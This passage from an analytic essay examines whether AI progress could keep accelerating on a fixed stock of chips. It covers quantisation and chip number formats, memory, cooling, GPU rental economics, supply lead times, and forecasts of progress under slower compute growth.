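The Chinese models are good evidence that a given amount of compute can produce far more capability than it once did. Kimi K2 Thinking came out two and a half years after GPT-4, used a fifth of the training compute, and scored 19 points higher on Epoch AI's index. At the usual 6.5 points per step, that is an efficiency gain of almost 100-fold, or five- to sixfold a year. A US company whose chip supply stopped growing could expect to use every method behind that gain.

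Developers without the newest chips have gained from the methods of an industry whose richest members were spending billions of dollars a year on experiments, and they paid for only a small part of that. They also learn which directions are worth trying. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked very well. It kept the details secret, but DeepSeek knew it was possible and matched that first model in 130 days. A company at the front couldn't expect new methods to keep arriving at the same rate, because it also has to pay for the experiments that fail and has no stronger model to distil from.

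DeepSeek's engineering shows that scarcity can push researchers towards methods that save compute, as Cunningham and colleagues expect of a company with a fixed stock of chips. So far these methods haven't put Chinese companies in the lead. Epoch AI finds that US companies built every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025. That fits the view that leading takes more hardware than following, although larger staffs and higher pay would produce the same pattern. The Chinese companies' own stock of chips also grew throughout this period, so they weren't catching up on fixed hardware.

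The November 2026 rule could be a clearer test, because it cuts off much of the rented computing on a known date. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months. But US companies have also been making their models harder to distil, so a wider gap in 2027 could come from either change.

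## What older chips, memory and cooling systems can run

DeepSeek and Moonshot showed that recent methods can produce strong models on chips a generation or more behind the newest. But a company that stops buying hardware can't use every improvement. A new model may be too large for the memory in the company's old servers, or it may get its speed from a kind of arithmetic that their chips have no circuits for.

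### Fitting a trillion weights into one server

The memory a model needs is the number of its weights times the size of each. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantisation.

NVIDIA's DGX H100 is a typical older server, with eight H100 chips that have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, or 640 GB in all. Only the 4-bit version of the model fits, and it leaves about 140 GB of working memory, which mostly holds data on what each conversation has covered so far.

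In practice, less memory is left, because 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small group of weights, and some parts of a model usually stay at higher precision. The scaling factors bring NVIDIA's format to about 4.5 bits per weight. According to Digital Applied, the 4-bit version of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, takes up about 600 GB, which leaves about 40 GB free.

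If the stored data takes 70 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 9 GB. The server could then hold 15 such conversations at once with 140 GB free, or four with 40 GB free.

NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 chips so closely that they can share one copy of a model. These are NVIDIA's specifications for it, next to those of the older server:

| | Eight-chip H100 server | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
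|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 0.64 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Total memory speed | 27 TB per second | 1,400 TB per second |
| Link speed per chip | 0.9 TB per second | 3 TB per second |
| 16-bit arithmetic per chip (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) | 1 | 4 |
| 8-bit arithmetic per chip | 2 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit arithmetic per chip, for training | none | 35 |

The rack could hold the 600 GB model and about 2,200 long conversations. Nine separate H100 servers have the same number of chips but could hold only 36 conversations, because each server needs its own copy of the model. If they could share one copy, they could hold about 570. The faster links therefore account for more of the difference than the larger memory does.

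Memory speed limits how quickly a busy server generates text, because it must read the model's weights again for each new token. At 27 TB per second, the old server can read the 500 GB of weights at most 54 times a second, so each conversation gets at most 54 tokens a second. The rack could in theory read them 2,800 times a second, though its arithmetic speed or the links between its chips would limit it first.

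### Six kinds of update

Updates differ in which of these resources they need:

| Update | Memory size and speed | Links between chips | Arithmetic | On an eight-chip H100 server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same shape | No change | No change | No change | Runs as before |
| Larger model | More of both | Much more once it outgrows one server | More, in the same formats | About a trillion weights at most |
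| Longer reasoning | More of both | Little change | More, in the same formats | Runs, with fewer conversations at once |
| New number format | Usually less | Less data to move | New circuits for full speed | Often saves memory but no time |
| Reinforcement learning on many chips | Room for a whole copy of the model | New weights after each round | No new formats | Works well if the copy fits |
| New architecture | Can go either way | Can go either way | Large matrix multiplications | Depends on the design |

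A new set of weights for a model of the same size and design can be a valuable update, and it is the easiest kind to install because it takes exactly as much memory and time to run as the old set. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, kept the base model of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so a server that ran the old model can run the new one just as easily.

A larger model soon outgrows a single server. Ten trillion weights at 4.5 bits each take up 5.6 TB, so the weights alone would need nine H100 servers, which would have to exchange data for every token. An H100 can send about 450 GB per second to other chips in its own server but only about 50 GB per second to another server. The Rubin rack could hold the same model with 15 TB to spare.

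Training a model takes far more memory than running it, and 4-bit arithmetic saves little of that memory. NVIDIA's 4-bit training method keeps the main copy of each weight, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and the optimizer's records in 32-bit numbers. With a common optimizer such as AdamW, this takes 16 bytes per weight, or 16 TB for a trillion weights. That would fill 25 H100 servers, not counting the data they also need to store about the text being processed. A company with thousands of old chips has enough memory for this, but it has to split the model across many servers.

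Longer reasoning needs no new circuits, but it takes more time and memory. At 54 tokens a second, an answer that needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least half an hour. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* notes that the extra memory in that rack, Rubin's predecessor, leaves room for longer inputs and more stored data. An older server can do the same reasoning, but for fewer users at a time. AI systems doing research on old chips would therefore run in fewer copies and take longer to produce each result.

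Old machines can handle reinforcement learning fairly well because most of the work is generating attempts, which each server can do independently if it holds a whole copy of the model. The servers only need to receive new weights after each round of training. A server with eight links of 50 GB per second can receive 500 GB of weights in just over a second.

When a copy of a model has to span two servers, the slow link between them delays every token. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K2 Thinking on one server and on two. Across two servers, the model ran no faster with 4-bit weights than with 8-bit ones. Generation became much faster once the 4-bit model fitted into a single server of H200s, which have 141 GB of memory each.

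The model has to be trained with simulated rounding of its weights, or its behaviour when generating attempts drifts away from that of the version being trained. This simulation made the training step noticeably slower, which offset some of the time saved.

### Which chips can calculate in 8 and 4 bits

Any chip with enough memory can store 4-bit weights, but only some can calculate with them directly. NVIDIA's tables for its older and newer chips list these formats for its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the work in AI models:

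| Generation | Example | 8-bit arithmetic | 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (2017) | V100 | None | None |
| Ampere (2020) | A100 | Integers | Integers |
| Hopper (2022) | H100 | Integers and floating-point | None |
| Blackwell (2024) | B200 | Integers and floating-point | Floating-point |

Integer formats space their values evenly, while floating-point formats space them more closely near zero, which suits training because the numbers involved vary widely in size. Newer chips don't always support everything older ones did. Hopper, for example, dropped the 4-bit integer arithmetic that Ampere had.

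A chip without 4-bit circuits can store the weights in 4 bits and expand them to 16 bits just before using them. This saves memory and reduces the data the chip fetches for each token, but it doesn't speed up the calculation itself. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists this option for Ampere chips that support neither 8-bit nor 4-bit floating-point arithmetic.

A chip can run a model much more slowly if it lacks circuits for the model's number format. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · B300 · Precision Comparison* measured trillion-weight Kimi models on Blackwell chips, which have circuits for 4-bit floating-point numbers but not for 4-bit integers. At 73 tokens a second for each user, one chip produced 926 tokens a second with the floating-point version and 285 with the integer version. The ratio ranged from 2.6 to 4.7, depending on how quickly each user received an answer. Some of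 the difference may come from better-tuned code for the newer format.

Converting a model can recover part of this benefit on other chips. AMD describes changing Kimi K2.5 so that AMD's MI325X chips can calculate in 8 bits while the weights stay at 4 bits. An AI system could do this kind of conversion on the machines a company already has, but it couldn't add circuits that the chips lack.

### Training in 4 bits

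Blackwell chips do 4-bit arithmetic two to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, so training in 4 bits would be a major gain if the resulting model were equally good. This is difficult because a 4-bit floating-point number can take only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative.

NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, makes 4-bit numbers usable by giving every 16 of them their own scale. Suppose the largest of 16 weights is 0.03. The scale is then 0.03 ÷ 6, or 0.005. A weight of 0.012 is 2.4 on that scale, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.010. A single rounding error is harmless, but training combines trillions of calculations, and errors that are mostly in one direction accumulate.

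In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 62.58%, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. It did somewhat worse at coding, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%, though that gap may be noise.

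*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, in which NVIDIA trained a model with 550 billion weights in 4 bits on 20 trillion tokens. To check whether 4-bit training reduced quality, NVIDIA copied the model at three points and continued training the copies in 16 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies' on average. This makes a large hidden drop in quality unlikely, though it doesn't replace a comparison with a full 16-bit run, which would have been very expensive.

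A little more compute would close these gaps. With a scaling exponent of 0.15 and half of the loss reducible, about 5% more compute would close a gap of 0.4%, and 17% more would close a gap of 1.2%. Both increases are far smaller than the compute that 4-bit arithmetic saves.

None of the runs was entirely in 4 bits. NVIDIA kept about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, at higher precision because training broke down otherwise. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several methods and still needed some layers at higher precision. With every layer in 4 bits, training of their model with 8 billion weights broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% in 16 bits, it reached a trillion tokens, and the model's loss was less than 1.2% higher than in a full 16-bit run. For a model with 30 billion weights, the loss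 was within 0.81% of the 16-bit run's.

Short tests would have missed this failure. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Training 8 billion weights on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or ten weeks on an eight-chip H100 server at 30% of its peak. AI researchers could propose thousands of changes to a number format, but fixed hardware would limit how many they could test for long enough to tell which are safe.

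Research on 4-bit training brings little direct benefit to a company with only H100s, because its chips would have to emulate the format and would train more slowly. The company can still use 4-bit weights to run finished models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of finished models and finds nearly equal scores on most tests. Both versions scored 52.2% on one set of software tasks. The largest drop was on a test of command-line work, from 24.4% at 16-bit to 22.1% at 4-bit.

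### New architectures and the hardware lottery

Some new architectures are easier to run on older hardware. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary instead of data on every earlier token. This leaves more memory for other conversations. Other architectures need the newest equipment. A mixture-of-experts model whose experts are spread over dozens of chips works best when fast links connect all of those chips, which is why SemiAnalysis rates NVIDIA's 72-chip racks highly for such models.

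Existing machines also influence which architectures people find. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can look bad because it runs badly on current machines. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it harder to pursue unusual methods, which must compete with the methods the chips were built for.

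*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that language model researchers might neglect alternatives to transformers because chip designers optimise for transformers. One alternative is text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Such alternatives might eventually perform better than transformers on hardware designed for them.

The choice of number format closely follows the hardware. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking for 4-bit integers, and NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* lists both Hopper and Blackwell chips as suitable for running it. For Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, Moonshot switched to a 4-bit floating-point format, which Blackwell supports directly and Hopper doesn't.

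Hooker's hardware lottery has mixed implications for self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers limited to those chips would presumably get very good at finding methods that suit them, as DeepSeek did with its H800s, but they might never discover that a different kind of chip would have made another approach far better. Part of the lottery concerns software, though, and AI could help a lot with that part. If an unusual architecture fails only because nobody has written fast code for it, an agent that can write such code with little effort would allow a fairer test of the architecture on the same machines.

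### Racks too hot for older halls

The newest machines also need more power and cooling than many older data halls can provide. The H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts (kW), and air can cool it. Even a rack of NVIDIA's previous generation, the GB300 NVL72, draws 132 to 140 kW, according to the maker's datasheet, *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026). Network World (2026) reports that air cooling works best for racks of 8 to 12 kW. Many older halls can supply and cool about 20 kW per rack.

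A rough calculation shows why air can't cool a 132 kW rack. The H100 server's fans move about half a cubic metre of air per second, and the rack would need 13 times as much, or nearly 7 cubic metres a second. In a cabinet 60 centimetres wide and 2.2 metres high, air would have to enter across the whole front at 5 metres a second and move much faster through the narrow gaps between components. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. If it warms by 10 °C as it flows through the rack, about three litres a second is enough.

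Racks above roughly 100 kW are cooled by liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips. An older hall usually has neither the pipes nor the electrical supply for such racks. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* concludes that these racks can't be installed in halls built for A100s without rebuilding the pipes and the electrical supply.

Air-cooled data centers can run liquid-cooled chips if heat exchangers are added. Meta's Catalina design, which Arnold and Bowman (2025) presented, places four racks of heat exchangers beside two racks of computing equipment. Liquid carries heat from the chips to the exchangers, and the room's ordinary air conditioning then removes it. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Plans Shift to Liquid Cooling for its Data Center Infrastructure* explains that this needs no water pipes from outside. The maker of the GB300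 rack sells a similar unit that can remove up to 200 kW.

These units allow a few hot racks, but they don't increase the total heat the hall can remove. A hall with 100 rack positions of 20 kW each can remove 2 megawatts of heat. It could run 14 racks of 140 kW, with most of its floor left empty or filled with heat exchangers.

Data halls that already have liquid cooling are easier to upgrade. NVIDIA says its Rubin racks fit existing liquid-cooled data centres. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the racks can also use cooling water as warm as 45 °C, which outdoor coolers can supply for much of the year with little refrigeration. Using less refrigeration can leave more of the site's power for the chips.

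### Replacing chips within the same megawatts

A company that can't get more electricity can still get more computing by exchanging old chips for new ones. Take a site with 100 megawatts. If servers used all of it, it could run about 78,000 H100s. NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin chips in a site of that size:

| | 78,000 H100s | 40,000 Rubin chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (10¹⁸ FLOP per second) | 78 | 160 | 2.1 |
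| 8-bit arithmetic | 155 | 700 | 4.5 |
| Fastest format for training | 155 (8-bit) | 1,400 (4-bit) | 9 |
| Memory (thousand TB) | 6.3 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Memory speed (thousand TB per second) | 260 | 800 | 3 |

The comparison favors the H100s because it leaves no power for cooling. If cooling and other equipment used a fifth of the power supply, all the ratios would rise by a quarter.

The size of the gain depends mostly on the number format. Software that still trains in 16 bits gets only about twice as much arithmetic from the same power. chuanli11 (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, guesses that most unchanged software will run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on Rubin as on GB300, and notes that NVIDIA's claims of 3.5 to 5 times apply to 4-bit work.

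A limit on power therefore restricts a company less than a limit on chips. Replacing H100s with Rubin chips on the same power gives 4.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, about a typical year's growth in training compute. But the company still has to buy 40,000 new chips, so this is not self-improvement on fixed hardware, and the company can make this swap only once.

A fixed limit on power also shortens the economic life of old chips. CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that an operator short of power has to compare what old and new chips earn per kilowatt, and that the old ones become uneconomical once the new ones earn enough more.

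In August 2026, an H100 rented for close to $3 an hour and a B200 for about $5.65, according to iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). With its share of the server, an H100 draws about 1.3 kW, which costs 13 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator with spare power should keep the H100 running as long as it earns more than the cost of electricity and some maintenance.

Without spare power, an owner has to remove 1.43 H100s to install a B200, because a B200 draws 1,000 watts and an H100 draws 700. If the B200 costs $40,000 with its share of the server, and the owner wants that back in three years, it earns $4.13 an hour after deducting $1.52 an hour for the purchase. The 1.43 H100s are worth keeping only if they earn at least as much, which is $2.89 an hour each. The power shortage has therefore raised the hourly rent at which an H100 becomes obsolete from 13 cents to $2.89,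 so an H100 that rented for $3 was only just worth keeping.

### Why old chips are still in use

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. Feeley (2026) reports in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* that Meta extended this period to 5.5 years for most of its servers in 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion. The investor Michael Burry has accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by assuming that chips last this long. Tom's Hardware cites an unnamed Google engineer who put the service life of such chips at one to three years.

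So far, rents have supported the longer estimates. One-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and some customers renewed at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. By October 2026, H100 rents were roughly a third higher than in January, and even A100 rents had risen slightly, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after their release.

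*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that posted rental prices fell for the oldest chips and rose for newer ones. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for chips from 2024 or later rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, although the models on offer changed. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips.

High rents for old chips are better evidence of scarcity than of how well those chips run new models. When customers can't get enough Blackwell chips, they pay more for older ones, and prices could fall quickly if supply caught up. Old chips can also stay in use because of the building they are in. An air-cooled hall full of A100s can't take the newest racks, so its power has no better use until someone rebuilds it, and the A100s can be worth running even if they earn less per kilowatt than a Rubin chip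 would.

Better software is another reason old chips stay useful. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 17 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so it fits on a V100 with 32 GB. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that V100s still run some medium-sized language models. Distillation makes models of this size more capable, so an old chip can do more valuable work each year.

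SemiAnalysis reports that large mixture-of-experts models run best on the newest racks, while H100s can still offer the best value for some training. This is almost the reverse of the usual assumption that chips are first used to train large models and later to run them. A company with a fixed stock of chips of mixed ages could therefore run its AI researchers on the newest racks and their smaller experiments on H100s and A100s. This would get more research out of the older chips than trying to fit the largest models on them, although experiments that need 4-bit arithmetic or very large models would still compete with the AI researchers for space on the newest racks.

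## Supply of chips, memory and power, and what a slowdown would do

Companies keep old chips running partly because they can't get enough new ones, even though the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. No leading developer has had to improve its models on a fixed stock of chips for long. That could change even if nobody decides on a freeze, because some inputs to new computing capacity take years to expand.

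### How fast computing is growing

The 3.3× average includes an exceptional 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's success and the amount of computing added each quarter grew at about 6× a year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that it had grown at about 2.5× a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and the figures don't yet include Nvidia's Rubin chips.

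Total computing keeps growing even if shipments don't, because each year's chips add to those already running. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million, three times the figure a year earlier. Starting from there, this is how much the total would grow each year if no chips were retired and a dollar bought 30% more computing every year:

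| | Shipments keep growing 2.5× a year | Spending on chips stays flat | Shipments stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2.7× | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| Second year | 2.6× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Third year | 2.5× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| All three years | 17× | 4.5× | 3× |

Even if spending stayed flat, the world would have 4.5 times as much AI computing power after three years, so a slowdown would be much milder than the freeze that most growth models assume.

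The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6× in a year, while the capacity for 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6×, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The first figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which have improved a lot in the newest racks. If AI agents doing research and the experiments they run each got a constant share of the chips, the number of agents would grow almost twice as fast as the arithmetic available to test their ideas.

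### Lead times for each input

Chip manufacturing is the slowest input to expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, needs two to three years to build a factory and another one to two years to bring it to full output, its chief executive C.C. Wei said in remarks quoted by SemiWiki. A factory begun now would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). They include a factory in Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028, and a second factory in Arizona, which TSMC has brought forward to the third quarter of 2027. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025.

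More AI research could do little to speed up construction, but it could plausibly help more in existing factories, by finding the causes of defects or designing chips that do more with the same area of silicon.

Packaging, which joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory, can expand faster. *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware) cites estimates that TSMC can package chips from about 106,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027. Packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a delivery time of at least seven to nine months.

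Testing is also slowing output, and AI could help with it sooner. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip, and that a Rubin chip could take up to seven times as long. Part of testing is software, so if an AI system wrote a test program that caught the same faults in half the time, the same equipment could check twice as many chips.

Memory is likely to stay scarce for longer. Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026) reports that Micron, one of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, has already committed much of its 2027 output, and that the shortage could get worse in 2028. It also reports that the chip designer AMD now plans supplies with its partners three to five years ahead, up from one or two. As an investment newsletter, it is weak evidence on exact dates, but a long wait is likely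 because producing more memory also requires new factories. AI research can reduce the memory each model needs, for example through 4-bit weights, much sooner than it can increase production.

Power is a different kind of constraint because a data centre needs a grid connection and large transformers, which often take years to get. AI could shorten the engineering studies for a connection, but not the time it takes to resolve local objections or manufacture heavy equipment. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects to have more than 10 by the end of 2027, which would require growth of at least 2.3× a year.

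So far, power and cooling haven't stopped the largest sites from growing. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. New sites can be built with liquid cooling, which avoids having to fit hot racks into older halls. Once a building is ready, installation is fairly quick. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to go from delivery to revenue. By the end of that year, it took weeks.

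Funding involves no construction delay, but investors and lenders can withdraw it quickly. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP, and says this spending already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the expansion. According to Reuters, the Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI is adding to risks in the global financial system. More capable AI would make the expansion easier to fund if it brought in more revenue, but lenders could lose confidence before it did.

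### What a company could gain by moving chips

A company that couldn't get new chips could still move existing ones from serving users to research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training and half for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If OpenAI had stopped serving users altogether, its research compute would have doubled, with no chips left to move after that. Its total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so that doubling equals about six months of its normal growth.

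The gain from giving research all the chips depends on the share it already has. Going from a quarter of the chips to all of them is a fourfold increase, while going from 80% to all of them is only a 1.25-fold increase.

In Greenblatt's formula, research compute has an exponent of 0.45, so doubling compute would make progress 37% faster if labour stayed the same. The speed of progress would double only if the extra chips also doubled the amount of labour, as they could if AI did all the research. If the chips were instead used to double the size of a training run, they would add about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about four months of progress at the recent rate.

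OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so taking all the chips from customers would also cut off the revenue that pays for them. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and without customers, investors would have to cover that. Moving chips from customers to research is probably getting more expensive too, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. A partial move is more realistic, and raising research's share of the chips from 50% to 70% would give it 1.4 times as much compute.

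Companies can also rent chips from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 was already running when Anthropic took it over, and its capacity equals a quarter of all the computing Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had 10% to 15%. If OpenAI could rent every other AI chip in the world, it would have 7 to 10 times as much computing, or about three doublings. Google could expand more than most developers using its own machines. It had roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, of which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million, though the second figure is very uncertain.

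This reserve could run out within a few years. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their computing could hardly grow faster than the world's total. To keep quadrupling it, they would need investment across the industry to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

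### Feedback loops through chip design and production

AI could also speed up the supply of chips. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, which differ in what AI improves and how long each improvement takes to produce better AI.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the methods applied after pre-training. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, though fine-tuning an existing one takes much less.

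In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits. This work leads to better chips, which then train and run better AI. Factories need months to adopt a new technology and many more months to produce a large stock of chips with it.

In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips. A factory takes years to build and, by Wei's figures, three to five years to reach full output. The software loop could run 12 to 20 times in those three to five years.

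Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over software development first, then chip engineering, then chip production. Software developers can generate much of the data needed to automate their own work, and can test the results on a computer. Chip engineering comes later because engineers learn many of their skills from experienced colleagues and run their experiments in the physical world. Production comes last because it also needs advanced robots.

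The slower loops are more likely to sustain acceleration once AI has taken over the work:

| Loops that AI runs | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software only | about 50% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | about 90% |

The figure for chip technology is based on the historical record, in which each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. The return to AI labour alone would be lower, because thinking is only one of those inputs and chips are now closer to their physical limits. The figure for chip production is based on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and that output more than doubles if they also improve robot designs. All these probabilities are rough judgements that leave out regulation and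 conflict.

Only newly made chips can use a new design, so the chip technology loop depends on how many chips factories produce. When shipments grow 2.5× a year, chips less than a year old make up about 60% of the total, and a better design soon accounts for most of the world's computing. After three years of flat shipments, chips less than a year old would make up 22%. A slowdown in production would therefore also delay the benefits of better designs.

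In the examples Google has made public, AI has done useful but narrow work in chip design. AlphaChip, a reinforcement learning system, arranged blocks of circuits on several generations of Google's AI chips. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, the system that sped up Gemini's training by 1%, had also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future chip. Engineers still designed most of each chip, which is far from the full automation that the chip technology loop assumes.

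Progress could therefore still speed up later if the software loop dies out. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a short software explosion multiplies effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows down. Slower explosions follow that also use more and better chips. These later explosions would be recursive self-improvement, but not on fixed hardware.

### How better models pay for more chips

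One feedback loop through hardware is already running, and it doesn't require AI to design or build anything. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips, which help make better models. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. It can work across a whole economy, where AI raises output, or within a single company, where it raises revenue. They consider it self-evident that the company-level loop is already happening.

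Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Its compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third. It had spent $433 million in all of 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to include this loop. The strengths of three channels now have to add up to more than 1:

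- better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the algorithms
- more capable AI earns money for training compute and data, which make it more capable
- more capable AI earns money for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

On their figures, the first channel has a strength of about 0.6, because each index point raises research effort by 9% when 15% is needed. The other two channels then need to contribute only 0.4. A 2.7-fold increase in compute adds about six index points, so if training compute supplied all of the 0.4, each extra point would have to raise spending on new chips by about 6%. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing 4× a year while the best score on the index rose 14 points a year, so spending has grown by about 10% per point.

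In theory that is more than enough, but the calculation overstates the effect of better models. Anthropic's spending also grew because investors expected future profits and customers were still discovering what existing models could do. The calculation also assumes that extra money buys extra chips at the same price. This is roughly true for one company, which can outbid others, but not for the industry when factories are already full. Rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, so some of the extra money went to higher prices instead of more computing.

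When revenue from better models pays for more chips, it is harder to tell whether AI can improve itself on fixed hardware. Suppose AI researchers find a method that makes a model more useful, customers pay more for it, and the company doubles its chips. In one sense the software improvement caused the whole gain, but half of the increase in effective compute may have come from the new chips. An economist who looks only at the company's accelerating progress can't tell whether it would have accelerated without them.

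The effect of a slowdown also depends on its cause. If chip purchases stop growing because investors lose confidence, better software can bring in revenue and restart that growth. If a blockade stops exports from Taiwan, or governments cap the amount of computing, extra revenue buys few additional chips and mostly raises the price of existing ones.

### Forecasts of progress with slower compute growth

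*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, gives the most explicit forecast of what a slowdown would do. It uses the model behind their estimate of algorithmic progress, in which only experiment compute produces better algorithms. Under this model, if compute doubles half as often, so does the time horizon, so a doubling that used to take 7 months would take 14.

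The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, spending grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and more slowly after that. The forecast also assumes that computing per dollar keeps improving as before. On the old trend, AI agents reach 50% reliability in 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. The slowdown moves that to 2033, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because agents reach them later, after growth has slowed.

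Some of their checks support these results, while others lengthen the delays. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by 45% rather than 50%. They also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, more compute went with longer horizons at a similar rate, but the benefit tapered off somewhat in the largest models. If this tapering is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

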